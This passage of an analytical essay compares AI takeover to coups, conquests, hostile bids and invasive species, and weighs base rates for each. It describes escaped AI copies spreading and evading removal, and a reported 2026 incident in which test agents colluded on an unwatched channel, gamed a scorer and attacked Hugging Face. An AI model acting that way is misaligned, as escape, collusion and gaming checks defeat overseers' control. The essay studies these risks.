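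### The five questions for each comparison

The comparisons differ most in who acts and how people could regain control. Gradual disempowerment, treated here as the modern form of the corporations argument, doesn't require the unauthorised aim that the copies share in the test scenario. Copies with such an aim could still speed it up, for example by advising companies to dismiss their human managers.

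| | Hostile bid | East India Company | Corporations and gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Copies with money, working through companies that have human directors | Copies that a government has hired for a task such as collecting taxes | Many AI systems doing ordinary jobs, with or without a shared aim |
| What counts as winning? | Owning most of the economy and also controlling the authorities that enforce ownership | Governing, perhaps behind a ruler who keeps his title | There may be no winner, but humans can no longer steer the economy or the state |
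| What decides the outcome? | Money, the rules on who may buy, and whether owners sell | Whether the copies gain revenue and force of their own before the government can dismiss them | Whether people resist while others still need their work |
| How much warning is there? | Probably years, if people can trace who owns what | Years or decades, though each step may look like a normal contract | Possibly decades, but without one event that alarms everybody |
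| How far can people undo it? | Governments can cancel purchases while they still control the courts and police | A state that controls vital supplies can take power back, but may keep it | Reversal gets harder as votes and strikes lose their force |

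## AI takeover as the spread of an invasive species

An invasive species is an organism that people have carried outside its natural range, where it has spread and done harm. Like gradual disempowerment, an invasion can happen without a conspiracy. Rabbits overran large parts of Australia just by eating and breeding. People who compare AI systems to an invasive species fear that humans could similarly lose control to systems that multiply and take over what humans rely on.

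### The stages of an invasion

*Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023) divides an invasion into transport, introduction, establishment and spread. The muskrat, a North American rodent, went through all four stages in Europe. People shipped muskrats across the Atlantic and kept some on a farm near Prague, where five escaped in 1905. These bred in the wild until the population could sustain itself, and according to *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* (2025), their descendants invaded the whole continent in less than three decades.

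In the test scenario, the developer's servers correspond to the farm. The copies escape when they start running on outside servers. They establish themselves when they can pay for those servers and replace lost copies, and they spread when they multiply faster than people can remove them.

### What decides whether a species spreads

Ecologists call the number of individuals released "propagule pressure". *Invaders on the Wing* reports that they widely agree it strongly affects whether a species establishes itself. *The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success* (Capellini, Baker and colleagues, 2015) found that mammals were better at establishing and spreading when people put more effort into introducing them, and that mammals producing more young were also better at both.

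A standard model of population growth shows why numbers matter. Suppose each animal reproduces at a rate *b* and dies at a lower rate *d*, independently of the others. The chance that the descendants of *n* founders all die out is:

(*d* / *b*)ⁿ

If the death rate is 80% of the birth rate, a single founder's line has an 80% chance of dying out, even though the population would grow on average. With five founders the chance is 33%, and with 20 it is about 1%. Repeated releases help a species establish itself for the same reason.

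AI copies would fit this model badly. They are not independent, so a single method of detection might be enough to remove all 20 at once. But the model also ignores the difficulty small groups of animals have in finding mates, which software would not face. A few escaped copies could therefore be more or less dangerous than a few escaped muskrats, depending on whether anyone knew how to find the copies.

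Whether a species spreads also depends on its new environment. *Ecological similarities and dissimilarities between donor and recipient regions*, a study of 11,604 plant species, found that plants are more likely to establish themselves where the climate resembles their native one. The sea walnut, a jelly-like sea animal, contributed to the collapse of anchovy stocks in the Black Sea by eating the anchovies' food, but had no such effect in the Mediterranean, the Baltic or the North Sea. Data centres around the world use similar hardware and software, so escaped copies of an AI would find familiar conditions in many places, provided the machines were powerful enough.

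Invaders may also benefit from leaving their predators and diseases behind. Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012), in *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, reviewed 106 tests of this idea and found that 54% supported it. Only 29% of 129 tests supported the idea that ecosystems with more native species resist invaders better. Ecology therefore offers little support for some people's hope that a variety of AI systems would keep any one of them in check.

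Finally, a species may be present long before it spreads. The amethyst gem clam lived in small numbers in the western United States for more than 50 years. Then the European shore crab, another invader, reduced the population of a competing native clam, and the gem clam multiplied. A few copies of an AI on scattered servers might likewise do little harm for years, until computing became cheaper or defenders relaxed. A long quiet period would therefore be weak evidence that the copies were harmless.

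### The tens rule

The best-known base rate in invasion biology is the tens rule, proposed by the biologist Mark Williamson. Under this rule, about 10% of the species that people transport escape or are released, about 10% of those establish themselves, and about 10% of the established species become invasive, so about 1 transported species in 1,000 becomes invasive. Williamson allowed each step to range from 5% to 20%, which gives an overall rate between 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 125.

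Later studies gave the tens rule little support. Jeschke and colleagues found that only 28% of 74 tests agreed with it, and that it did worst for vertebrates. *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2005) covers every freshwater fish, mammal and bird native to either continent. About half of the species people introduced to the other continent established themselves, and about half of those spread. If all three steps in the tens rule had a 50% success rate, 1 transported species in 8 would become invasive, 125 times as many as the rule predicts.

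However, Jeschke and Strayer did not measure the share of transported animals that escaped. They measured the share of all native species that people had introduced to the other continent, and found that it was only about 5%. The result therefore depends on where the count begins:

| Where the count begins | Calculation | Share that becomes invasive |
|---|---|---|
| Transported species, under the tens rule | 10% × 10% × 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
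| Transported species, if every step succeeds half the time | 50% × 50% × 50% | 1 in 8 |
| Introduced species, under the tens rule | 10% × 10% | 1 in 100 |
| Introduced vertebrates, using Jeschke and Strayer's rates | 50% × 50% | 1 in 4 |
| All native vertebrates, using Jeschke and Strayer's rates | 5% × 50% × 50% | 1 in 80 |

The share of established species that count as invasive also depends on the definition of "invasive". Jeschke and Strayer counted species that spread, while Roy and colleagues count only those with documented harm, which makes 14% of established alien vertebrates invasive. *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024), from the American research centre NE CASC, reports on a study of more than 12,000 plant species that put the share of established species that do harm at 17% to 25%. The rate ranged from 7.2% on some mainlands to 33% on tropical islands.

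These figures don't estimate the chance of an AI takeover, because even a harmful invader rarely comes to dominate everything around it. Roy and colleagues report evidence of harm for more than 3,500 species, but only 218 of them, about 6%, have been documented as causing local extinctions. Some extinctions probably went unrecorded. Still, an argument that an AI's copies would spread needs at least one more step to show that they would control most of what humans now control, and the invasion data give no rate for that step.

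### Eradication and border controls

People have removed many invasive species. Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication*, compiled 1,550 attempts to eradicate invasive vertebrates from 998 islands. They report a success rate of 88%, or 1,081 of 1,227 completed attempts. The rate excludes 167 cases in which the animals came back, and falls to 78% if those count as failures. Spatz and colleagues also warn that people underreport failures.

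Eradication is easier on islands because the sea stops survivors from leaving and newcomers from arriving. Small islands are easier still, since a team has to reach every animal. According to *Reduced vertebrate diversity independent of spatial scale following feral swine invasions*, 78% of successful rodent eradications took place on islands smaller than 100 hectares. Acting early helps in a similar way, because a new population is usually small and lives in few places. Most attempts in the sea and in connected rivers and lakes have failed.

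A data centre with no outside connections is like a small island, while the internet is more like connected water. If copies of an AI reached the internet, the 88% success rate would therefore be the wrong one to use. That rate also comes from campaigns against rats, goats and cats, which don't understand that humans are trying to eradicate them. Copies that could read the defenders' plans would be harder to remove.

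Defenders would also suffer the side effects of removing an AI. Poison was the main method in 95% of successful rat eradications, and most of the islands were uninhabited. On inhabited islands, the overall success rate was 82%. Shutting down every server that might hold a copy of the AI would be like using poison on an inhabited island, because hospitals and banks use the same machines.

Roy and colleagues conclude that prevention is the most cost-effective way to manage invasions. Ships used to carry alien species into the Great Lakes in their ballast water, which they take on for stability and later discharge. Between 1959 and 2006, people discovered a new alien species there every seven months on average. After Canada and the United States introduced rules on ballast water in 2006 and 2008, the number of newly established species fell by 85%.

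Halving the chance of any one step halves the chance of the whole invasion, so the arithmetic alone doesn't favour stopping a species at the border. The case for prevention is that early steps cost less to block and that failure at a later step may be permanent. For an AI developer, this is a reason to spend more on keeping the model inside its servers than on plans to hunt down copies afterwards. But prevention is limited by the least protected point of entry, and 83% of countries have no law specifically on invasive species. Similarly, a strict rule for AI developers in one country would do little to stop a copy from escaping in another.

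Border controls also can't keep out species that people choose to let in. Furriers imported American mink into Europe, where the animals escaped and spread at the expense of the European mink, according to the Cary Institute, an ecology research centre. People will likewise deploy AI systems widely because they are useful, so inspectors would have to judge which useful systems are safe, as well as catch those that get in unnoticed.

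### How writers on AI use the comparison

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside ask readers to imagine a new species of human. Its members think and act 30% faster each year, which makes them nearly 14 times as fast after ten years. They can also instantly produce adult offspring for a few thousand dollars, and they don't die of old age. Hendrycks and his co-authors think such a species would eventually have more influence over the future than we do, and that AI systems could similarly become like an invasive species that outcompetes humans.

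The conclusion follows easily from the assumptions, so the argument depends on whether AI systems would have these abilities. Copying software is already cheap, but the copies would still need people to supply chips and electricity. The imaginary species would grow much more slowly if it had to buy all its food from the humans it was displacing.

In *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, Miller cites rabbits in Australia, brown tree snakes on Guam and rats on oceanic islands as evidence that a small introduction can lead to dominance over an ecosystem. The snakes wiped out the Guam flycatcher, a bird found nowhere else. But Miller set out to collect precedents for disaster, so he chose invasions that succeeded. His examples show that a small introduction can be enough, but they leave out the many species that arrived and died out. In one worldwide set of 1,466 bird introductions, 51% failed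 to establish a population.

Both works also argue that humans came to dominate other species through intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an unarmed person would lose a fight with a tiger, yet humans control the fate of all tigers. AI systems much more intelligent than people might put us in the tiger's position.

This argument differs from the one about rabbits, which are evidence about growth because they succeeded by breeding quickly in a place that suited them, not by outwitting other species. The human case is evidence about intelligence, but a single case cannot show how often a cleverer species takes over. An AI that could copy itself easily and out-think people would have both advantages, and neither precedent shows how much stronger the combination would be.

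### Displacement without intent

Invasive species can displace native species without wanting to, whereas a coup or conquest needs people to plan and lead it. According to Roy and colleagues, invaders most often harm native species by changing the habitat, for example the soil or water (27% of documented cases). Competition accounts for 24% and predation for 18%.

Hendrycks and colleagues likewise argue that AI systems could disregard human interests as casually as someone with nothing against ants removes a colony from a lawn. They call any trait "selfish" if it expands AI systems' influence at humans' expense, whether or not the system has a concept of humans. By this definition, an AI that runs part of a power grid is selfish if people depend on it too much to switch it off, and so is a chatbot so charming that its users would protest if its developer deleted it.

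Someone looking for plots would miss a takeover of this kind, just as they would miss gradual disempowerment. But if the systems crowded people out without controlling anything, as a weed can cover a lake, it would not be a takeover.

### Whether AI systems evolve

Hendrycks and colleagues think selfish traits will become common among AIs because natural selection applies to them. They rely on the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, they must pass on their characteristics, and some variants must propagate faster than others. They think AI meets these conditions because developers make many different systems, build new models on their most successful old ones, copy their rivals, and drop the products that fail.

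A sceptic can accept all three conditions and still reject the conclusion. Wheat and dairy cows also meet them, but farmers decide which ones reproduce, and the result suits the farmers. If developers choose which AI systems to keep, the process may be closer to selective breeding than to natural selection.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that developers have only nominal influence over this choice, because a company that puts safety first will lose to one that doesn't. As evidence, they cite OpenAI's move from a non-profit to a "capped-profit" structure, and the commercial turn of Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded to focus more on safety. These examples show that competition changed how two companies raised money, but not that either would keep a model it had caught deceiving its customers. The reply is stronger for models that nobody catches. If detection is poor, an AI that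 follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" would have an advantage over one that never breaks the law, because it has more options.

The speed of selection also matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a deceptive variant makes up 1% of the AI systems in use, and that its numbers relative to the others grow by 5% with each generation of models. It would need about 94 generations to reach half of the total. If its advantage were 50%, it would need about 11. With a new generation every six months, the first case would take about 47 years and the second less than six. People would have time to notice and correct the problem in the first case, but perhaps not in the second.

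Breeding animals to serve people also doesn't ensure that they will be harmless in the wild. Goats, cats and pigs, which people bred for their own purposes over thousands of years, are among the animals that conservationists now try to remove from islands. People transported them because they were useful, and their usefulness didn't stop them from thriving once they escaped. However, Jeschke and Strayer (2006), in *Determinants of vertebrate invasion success in Europe and North America*, found that people were much more likely to introduce game species than other animals, but that game species tended to be less likely to establish themselves and spread. Similarly, the traits that make an AI system popular may be of little use to it on a stolen server.

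In the test scenario, selection would have little effect at first because the copies are nearly identical, but they could still spread as invasive muskrats do. The evolutionary argument applies better to a market of competing AI systems that have not escaped and share no aim.

### Where AI systems differ from invaders

Because humans design AI models, they can test a model before they release it, change it, or decide not to build it. Native species had no such control over the animals that displaced them. The flycatchers of Guam, for example, could not inspect the brown tree snake before it arrived or breed a tamer one. In an ordinary invasion, humans are also a third party that intervenes to protect the native species. In an AI takeover, humans would be the native species and would have to defend themselves, though they would be far more capable of doing so than any bird.

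Invasive species can also feed themselves. Until robots can power and repair the computers that AI copies run on, the copies would be more like a crop that dies out when farmers stop tending it.

Other differences favour the AI. Muskrats spread outwards at a steady pace, so people could map their advance and predict where they would be next year, whereas software can cross an ocean in seconds. The copies in the test scenario also have an aim and, unlike muskrats, could look for gaps in border inspections designed to catch passive stowaways. Once they do this, however, they behave more like insurgents than like an invasive species, and the lessons about unplanned growth no longer describe them well.

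### The copies as an invader

For the test scenario, the comparison gives these answers:

1. Every copy that can get more copies of itself running acts, from wherever it happens to be. The copies need no leader and no common plan, and their shared aim matters only if it affects how fast they multiply.
2. A species succeeds when its population sustains itself and spreads, but that alone would not be an AI takeover.
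3. The outcome depends on how many copies escape and how often, how well outside servers suit them, and whether anything there removes them faster than they multiply.
4. Warning may last for years, but people could mistake a delay for safety. Once rapid growth begins, it could be much faster than any animal's.
5. People have a good chance of removing the copies while they are few and confined to isolated machines. After they have spread through connected networks, complete removal may be impossible, although people could still limit their numbers by controlling chips and electricity.

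## How far the five comparisons lead to different conclusions

All five comparisons start from the same imagined copies of an AI model, but each would lead someone who relied on it alone to prepare for a different event. The table gives the answers to the five questions under each comparison. Its row on corporate takeover covers AI systems that buy their way to power.

| | Who acts? | What counts as winning? | What decides the outcome? | How much warning is there? | Can people undo it? |
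|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coup | Copies inside the company | The people who run the company, the power supply and the armed forces follow the copies' instructions | Whether the copies act together, and who staff and officials think is winning | Perhaps none, then hours or days | Yes, while the copies need human labour |
| Insurgency | Copies on outside servers | The copies survive and go on to control most of what humans control | Whether the copies replace their losses faster than people find them | Months or years, though early signs may look like crime | Mostly, but a hidden copy may remain |
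| Colonial conquest | Copies and their human allies | Most institutions obey the copies or their allies | How many people join, and how large the copies' advantage is | Months or years, but easy to misread | Rarely, once the alliance has won |
| Corporate takeover | Copies with money, working through companies | The copies own most of the economy and control the authorities that enforce ownership | Money, the rules on who may buy, and willing sellers | Probably years, if people can trace ownership | Yes, while governments control the courts and police |
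| Invasive species | Any copy that can get more copies running | The population sustains itself and spreads, which is not yet a takeover | How many copies escape, and whether people remove them faster than they multiply | Possibly years, then very fast growth | Yes on isolated machines, perhaps never on connected ones |

### What to defend, when to act and whether a loss is final

Suppose an AI developer can afford one large safety programme this year. If its managers expect a coup, they will test the copies of the model they trust most and rehearse a shutdown. If they expect something like an invasive species, they will spend the money on keeping the model on the company's servers. Neither programme would do much about AI systems that legally buy power stations or help one government defeat another. Regulators and diplomats would have to deal with those systems.

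The comparisons sometimes lead to conflicting advice. Forethought's suggestion that governments buy military AI from several suppliers makes sense against a coup, because different models would find it harder to plot together. But a government with five suppliers also has five companies from which a model could escape, and research on invasive species gives little reason to think that having a variety of models would stop an escaped one from spreading. Whether five suppliers are safer than one depends on whether a coup or an escape is the larger danger, which the comparisons can't show.

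People who use different comparisons would also disagree about how much a year with no visible sign of takeover should reassure them. Such a year is weak evidence of safety for anyone who expects a takeover to resemble a coup plotted in secret or an invasive species that spreads slowly at first. But if governments kept good records of ownership, a year in which no unexplained buyer acquired any power stations would be real evidence against a takeover by purchase.

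The comparisons also differ in how much time defenders have to respond. In an insurgency, defenders can try one method of finding copies of the AI and switch to another if it fails, while in a coup they may have time for only one attempt.

The last large difference is whether a loss is final. If humans lost power in a coup, they could still refuse to work for the new rulers, at least until robots could replace them. After the Spanish conquests, the Aztecs and Incas never recovered their empires. Someone thinking of coups may therefore accept a policy of learning from mistakes, while someone thinking of conquests will want proof of safety first.

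An AI system's defeat may not be final either. A developer that stopped an AI coup could end that attempt by deleting every copy of the system it held. But insurgents can fade away and return years later, and a species that failed to establish itself the first time can succeed after repeated releases. If AI takeover resembles either of these, there would be reason to prepare for another attempt after defeating the first rogue AI.

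### What holds under all five

Acting early is easier than acting late under every comparison, whether that means auditing trusted copies, keeping them off the internet, breaking up an alliance or blocking a purchase.

Under all five comparisons, a takeover could also begin with something ordinary, such as loyal work inside a company, petty online fraud, useful advice to a government, a generous offer for a data centre, or a few idle copies on a forgotten server. Defenders who wait for an obviously hostile act may respond too late.

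Finally, under all five comparisons, humans have a strong advantage as long as the copies depend on them for chips, electricity and repairs. This agreement is less informative than it looks, because the test scenario assumes that humans own the power supply and the hardware. If robots took over the power stations, humans would lose this advantage under every comparison.

People compare AI takeover to coups, conquests and biological invasions because in these cases something seized control or spread. Comparisons chosen for that reason will tend to agree that small beginnings are dangerous, so their agreement doesn't amount to five independent confirmations.

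### Conditioning events

Each success rate covers only cases in which a particular event, its conditioning event, has already happened. These events differ so much that the rates can't be ranked against each other.

| Data | What had already happened | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coups worldwide, 1950–2010 | Plotters openly moved against the chief executive | They held power for at least seven days | 49.7% |
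| Insurgencies in RAND's data | A group survived its early stage, and its war ended | The insurgents won outright | 36% |
| Hostile bids in the UK, 1990–2005 | A bidder made an offer that the board did not recommend | The bidder gained control | 43% |
| Vertebrates native to Europe or North America | People introduced them to the other continent | They established themselves and spread | About 25% |
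| Famous conquests | The conqueror won | The conqueror won | No usable rate |

To use any of these rates in a forecast, we have to put it in the right place. Adding permanence to the formula for a single attempt gives:

P(lasting takeover) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt) × P(permanence | success)

Here "success" means that AI systems seize control, and "permanence" means that people never win it back. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attempt is 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds is 50%, and the chance that a successful takeover is permanent is 20%. The chance of a permanent takeover is then 10% × 50% × 20% = 1%.

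In this example, the chance that AI systems seize control is 5%, and the chance of a takeover that lasts is 1%. About half of coups succeed, so using their success rate as the risk of AI takeover would give a figure ten times too high for seizing control and fifty times too high for a lasting takeover.

Coup data inform only the second factor, and they count a coup as successful if the group held power for a week. A forecaster who uses the 50% figure must therefore include everything that could go wrong for the AI after that week in the last factor, which makes 20% seem high.

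Invasion data don't fit this formula well, because they start from the introduction of a species, and the AI equivalent, an escaped copy, might not attempt a takeover. It would be more natural to multiply the chance of an escape by the chance that the copies spread and the chance that they then gain control. Ecologists have measured something like the chance of spread, but not the chance of gaining control.

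People who doubt that AI will take over can make the same mistake in the other direction. For example, they might apply the tens rule's figure of 1 in 1,000 to copies of an AI that are already on outside servers, when the rule's figure for species that have already escaped into the wild is 1 in 100.

The factors also affect one another. If better defences cut the chance of success from 50% to 25%, the chance of a lasting takeover in the example falls from 1% to 0.5%. If AI systems then became half as likely to try because they expected to lose, it would fall to 0.25%. But deterrence could also raise the success rate among the remaining attempts, since only the plotters with the best chances would go ahead. A high success rate can therefore occur alongside a low overall risk.

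The overall risk also depends on the number of attempts. If 20 developers each ran an independent 1% risk of a lasting takeover, the chance of at least one takeover would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

In 2023, Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried to estimate the overall risk without separating out attempts. He asked what usually happens when something resembling superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, and believed that nobody had done this systematically before. For each class of past events, he looked for a rate of extinction, a share of resources that the newcomer came to control, or both. These are his figures for the first fifty years, with the arithmetic mean followed by the range:

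| Reference class | What he counted | Extinction | Share of resources controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Animals that died out, or resources they lost, after humans or other capable species arrived | 6.69% (0 to 67%) | 5.99% (almost 0 to 50%) |
| Known extinction threats | Estimates for dangers such as asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war | 0.005% (0 to 0.056%) | Not estimated |
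| Governments and corporations | Their shares of spending, jobs and assets | Not estimated | 20% (4.7% to 50%) |
| Earlier inventions | Threatening inventions that caused extinction, and major ones that transformed society | 3.94% (0.61% to 6.33%) | 13.67% (1.25% to 17.8%) |
| AI systems so far | Deaths in reported incidents, and work that AI could automate | 0.07% (0 to 0.104%) | 30.5% (34.3% to 69.3%) |
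| Product defects | Recalls and safety problems of cars, drugs and meat | 2.29% (almost 0 to 58.5%) | Not estimated |

He gave the most weight to newly capable species, then to known extinction threats, and far less to the rest. Within each class, he first weighted the estimates equally, then reduced the weights of those that largely repeated each other and sometimes adjusted weights by intuition. He put the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages of 0.03% to 4%. He put the chance that AGI takes control of current human resources between 5% and 60%, with averages of 16% to 26%.

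The figures for control are expected shares of resources, not probabilities of a takeover. A figure of 20% could mean a one in five chance that AI controls all resources, or a certainty that it controls a fifth of them, and only the first would involve an AI takeover. Freitas-Groff also uses "takeover" more broadly than most people do, including cases where AI control benefits humans. Replying to a reader's question about this online, he said that people could keep their autonomy if they decided what the AI systems did with the resources. His rough guess was that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10% of our future.

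The extinction rate for newly capable species depends heavily on which species are counted. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out soon after humans reached them, so the rate is 50% if the reference class is humans alone. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions that the other seven had caused, so the average for great apes is 6.25%. Across about 450 primate species, it is 0.11%. All three rates are based on the same extinctions, and choosing between them means deciding whether a superhuman AI would resemble humans in particular or clever animals in general.

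The estimate for earlier inventions depends heavily on its starting assumption. No invention has caused human extinction, so the observed rate is zero, which would be too confident a forecast. Freitas-Groff instead starts from a standard statistical prior whose average is 50% and lowers it with each threatening invention that people survive. After *n* such inventions, the estimate is:

1 / (2 + 2*n*)

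With nine categories of threatening invention, this gives 5%. Those nine survivals are weak evidence, because even if each category had carried a 40% chance of extinction, humans would have survived all nine about 1% of the time. He suggests treating estimates from this class as an upper bound, because they leave out everything else we know, including how long humans have survived.

He calls the exercise rough and non-academic, and says its figures should not be the final word. Some of them are inconsistent. The table's mean for AI's share of the economy is below the bottom of its range. He also labels the extinction estimates "by 2070", although the fifty years in his method begin when superhuman AGI arrives. He concludes that a wide range of probabilities is consistent with history, and thinks an estimate of very high extinction risk requires either departing far from his reference classes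 or choosing narrowly among them.

### The choice of average

A forecaster who has settled on a set of classes still has to combine them. For newly capable species, the arithmetic mean of Freitas-Groff's extinction rates is 6.69%, but the geometric mean is 0.524%, almost 13 times lower. (A later part of his document gives 8.24% and 0.907% for the same quantity, so neither pair is exact.)

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the estimates divided by their number, so one high estimate can dominate the result. The geometric mean of two estimates is the square root of their product, which gives very low estimates much more influence. The arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.1% is about 5%, while the geometric mean is 1%. Freitas-Groff applies the geometric mean to odds, which makes little difference when probabilities are small. He replaces zeros with the next lowest value because a single zero would make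 the result zero.

These two methods give his overall averages for extinction, 0.03% and 4%. The second is more than 100 times the first, even though the evidence is identical.

Whether to use the arithmetic or geometric mean depends on what the estimates represent. If exactly one of the classes is the right guide, and the weights are our probabilities for which one it is, the rules of probability require the arithmetic mean. If every estimate is an imperfect guess at the same number, the geometric mean can be justified. Freitas-Groff reports both, which is more honest than choosing one after seeing the results.

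### Classes that he left out

One reader suggested that the other human species alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared are a closer match than mammoths or island birds. These other humans lived much as our ancestors did and competed with them for the same resources, as AI systems might compete with us.

Freitas-Groff replied that of about 18 species in our genus, he thought one, the Neanderthals, might have died out because of *Homo sapiens*, a rate of about 6%. He considered the evidence for *Homo floresiensis*, a small species from Indonesia, too rough to count. Including it would raise the rate to 11%. He also didn't count species that merged with ours by interbreeding, and he thought climate change was the best-supported explanation for most of the other extinctions.

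The reader wondered about that last point, because some scholars once blamed climate for the loss of the megafauna too, and most now blame humans. Freitas-Groff accepted that humans had killed off the megafauna, but noted that most of the extinctions in our own genus happened much earlier. The class the reader had found resembles our position more closely than most, but its record is too poor to give a reliable rate, so Freitas-Groff left it out. He did give more weight to newly capable species because of it.

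His classes include invasive mammals, as examples of newly capable species, and corporations, as owners of assets but not as bidders for other companies. They don't include coups, insurgencies or colonial conquests. He considered using the disappearance of indigenous peoples and their languages, which would have brought in some colonial history, but decided that much of it reflected absorption rather than extinction.

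His estimates therefore can't be checked against the success rate of coups, or multiplied by it. He estimates how likely the outcome is once superhuman AGI arrives, while a table of coups shows how often coups succeed once attempted. Someone who believes that AGI would almost never attempt a takeover can accept the coup data and still expect a lower risk than he does.

### The attack on Hugging Face

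The five comparisons can also be applied to a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. Investigators from Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later examined the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

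Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would read their records and fail them for cheating. Most attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

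The coup comparison captures how the agents joined, because like Singh's officers they watched what the others were doing. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Several recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human. If each of the 1,200 had had an independent 5% chance of reporting the others, about 60 would have done so. This is evidence that copies of a model can act together without informers, provided they have a channel the developer doesn't watch. The evidence is weaker because some of these agents saw no easy way to report anything. Unlike coup plotters, the agents did not try to replace anyone at OpenAI or give its staff orders.

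In other respects, they were more like insurgents, because they used a hijacked computing service outside OpenAI as a base and divided the work among themselves. But insurgents recruit their own fighters, whereas OpenAI had launched all of these agents and supplied the computers they ran on.

The attack also grew as Kokotajlo describes conquests growing, with an early success bringing allies who made the next success easier. Once an agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. No humans joined the agents, so the attack does not show whether AI systems could win over a government or a rebel faction.

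The agents bought nothing, so the attack had little in common with a hostile bid, but they came to resemble a corporation. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, others "owned" particular projects, and a system of holds and vetoes kept some of them from interfering with each other's work. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Together they achieved results that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent probably could not have. They also put a measurable score ahead of what OpenAI wanted, much like Grace's company that pursues only revenue.

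The events before the attack fit the invasive species comparison best. On 6 July, while dealing with an earlier security problem, OpenAI replaced the software that agents had been using to leave each other messages, which erased the messages. It restarted the tests the next day, and by 8 July agents had set up new message boards. This was like clearing an island of an invasive species and then releasing the same animals there again. But unlike muskrats, these agents planned break-ins.

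Defenders were only partly responsible for ending the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators don't know why, though they suspect that some outside process ended them. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. The investigation did not cover events after that date, and OpenAI has said that agents continued to compromise its own systems for some days.

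### Why it was not a takeover attempt

Nothing in the investigators' findings suggests that the agents wanted to control what humans control. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 66 also wanted shared infrastructure or login details, mainly because this access might help them or other agents pass a test. The agents often tried to deceive the scorer but rarely tried to deceive people. Some knowingly ended their own runs to help the others, which agents seeking power for themselves would be unlikely to do.

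An AI model did much of this analysis, including the count of motives, and the investigators did not have time to check that count in detail. They also did not study whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

In the invasive species comparison, it matters less that the agents did not try to take over, because a species can take over a lake without trying. Agents that kept acquiring access because it was useful for their tasks might in principle end up controlling a great deal, though these agents did not come close to that.

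Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, draws a more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She writes that, compared with known cases of AI cheating six months earlier, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months, the most advanced agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. Such a group could recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of its research. If governments and armies had come to depend on the company's AI by then, the group might be able to seize power.

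A commenter on Cotra's post proposed the simpler explanation that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task. Cotra could accept this, because her forecast is about later agents with longer-lasting aims. She concedes that these agents did not try hard to hide from people, but thinks they easily could have if they had been worried about human investigators. The attack supports her view on scale and cooperation, where it went far beyond earlier cases, but it is weaker evidence about ambition, because the agents were trying to get a passing score. Her "50%" is her estimate of how far AI systems have come, not the probability of a takeover.

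A record of takeover attempts should not include the attack. Counting it as a failed takeover would give a success rate of 0 out of 1, which would be falsely reassuring, while counting it as a successful break-in would give 1 out of 1. The attack does help explain how AI systems come to attempt things that nobody authorised, a question that coup data leave open. In this case, an impossible task and a shared message board were enough to lead to such an attempt.

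## Evidence that the chosen comparison shapes people's judgement

A developer who expects an AI takeover to resemble a coup would spend their safety budget differently from one who expects it to resemble the spread of an invasive species. But the comparison may not cause the difference, since each could decide on other grounds and then pick a comparison that suits the decision. Psychologists have tried to isolate the effect of comparisons by giving people the same problem with different comparisons attached.

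### Reminders of past wars

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich reported an early test in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). He asked 42 political science students how to resolve an imaginary international crisis. Each description contained irrelevant details that recalled either the Second World War or the Vietnam War. For example, refugees fled in railway boxcars in the Second World War version and in small boats in the Vietnam version. Students who read the Second World War version recommended a more forceful response.

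Gilovich found a similar effect among 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches, who rated imaginary players higher when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional. The samples are small, so these studies are better evidence that an irrelevant reminder can influence people than of how much it does.

Writers on AI can easily supply such reminders without meaning to. The same dormant copies of an AI bring insurgents to mind if a writer calls them "sleeper cells" and biology if the writer calls them "spores".

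### Who plays which part

In January 1991, a US-led coalition went to war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Supporters of the war compared the Iraqi president, Saddam Hussein, to Hitler, while opponents warned of another Vietnam. Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, used the Hitler comparison to study how people match a present event to a past one.

During the first two days of the 1991 Gulf War, Spellman and Holyoak asked 122 students in Los Angeles to suppose that Saddam Hussein was like Hitler. They then asked who or what in the Second World War corresponded to Iraq, the United States, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and President George Bush. Many students left important answers blank, and the main analysis used 42 of them.

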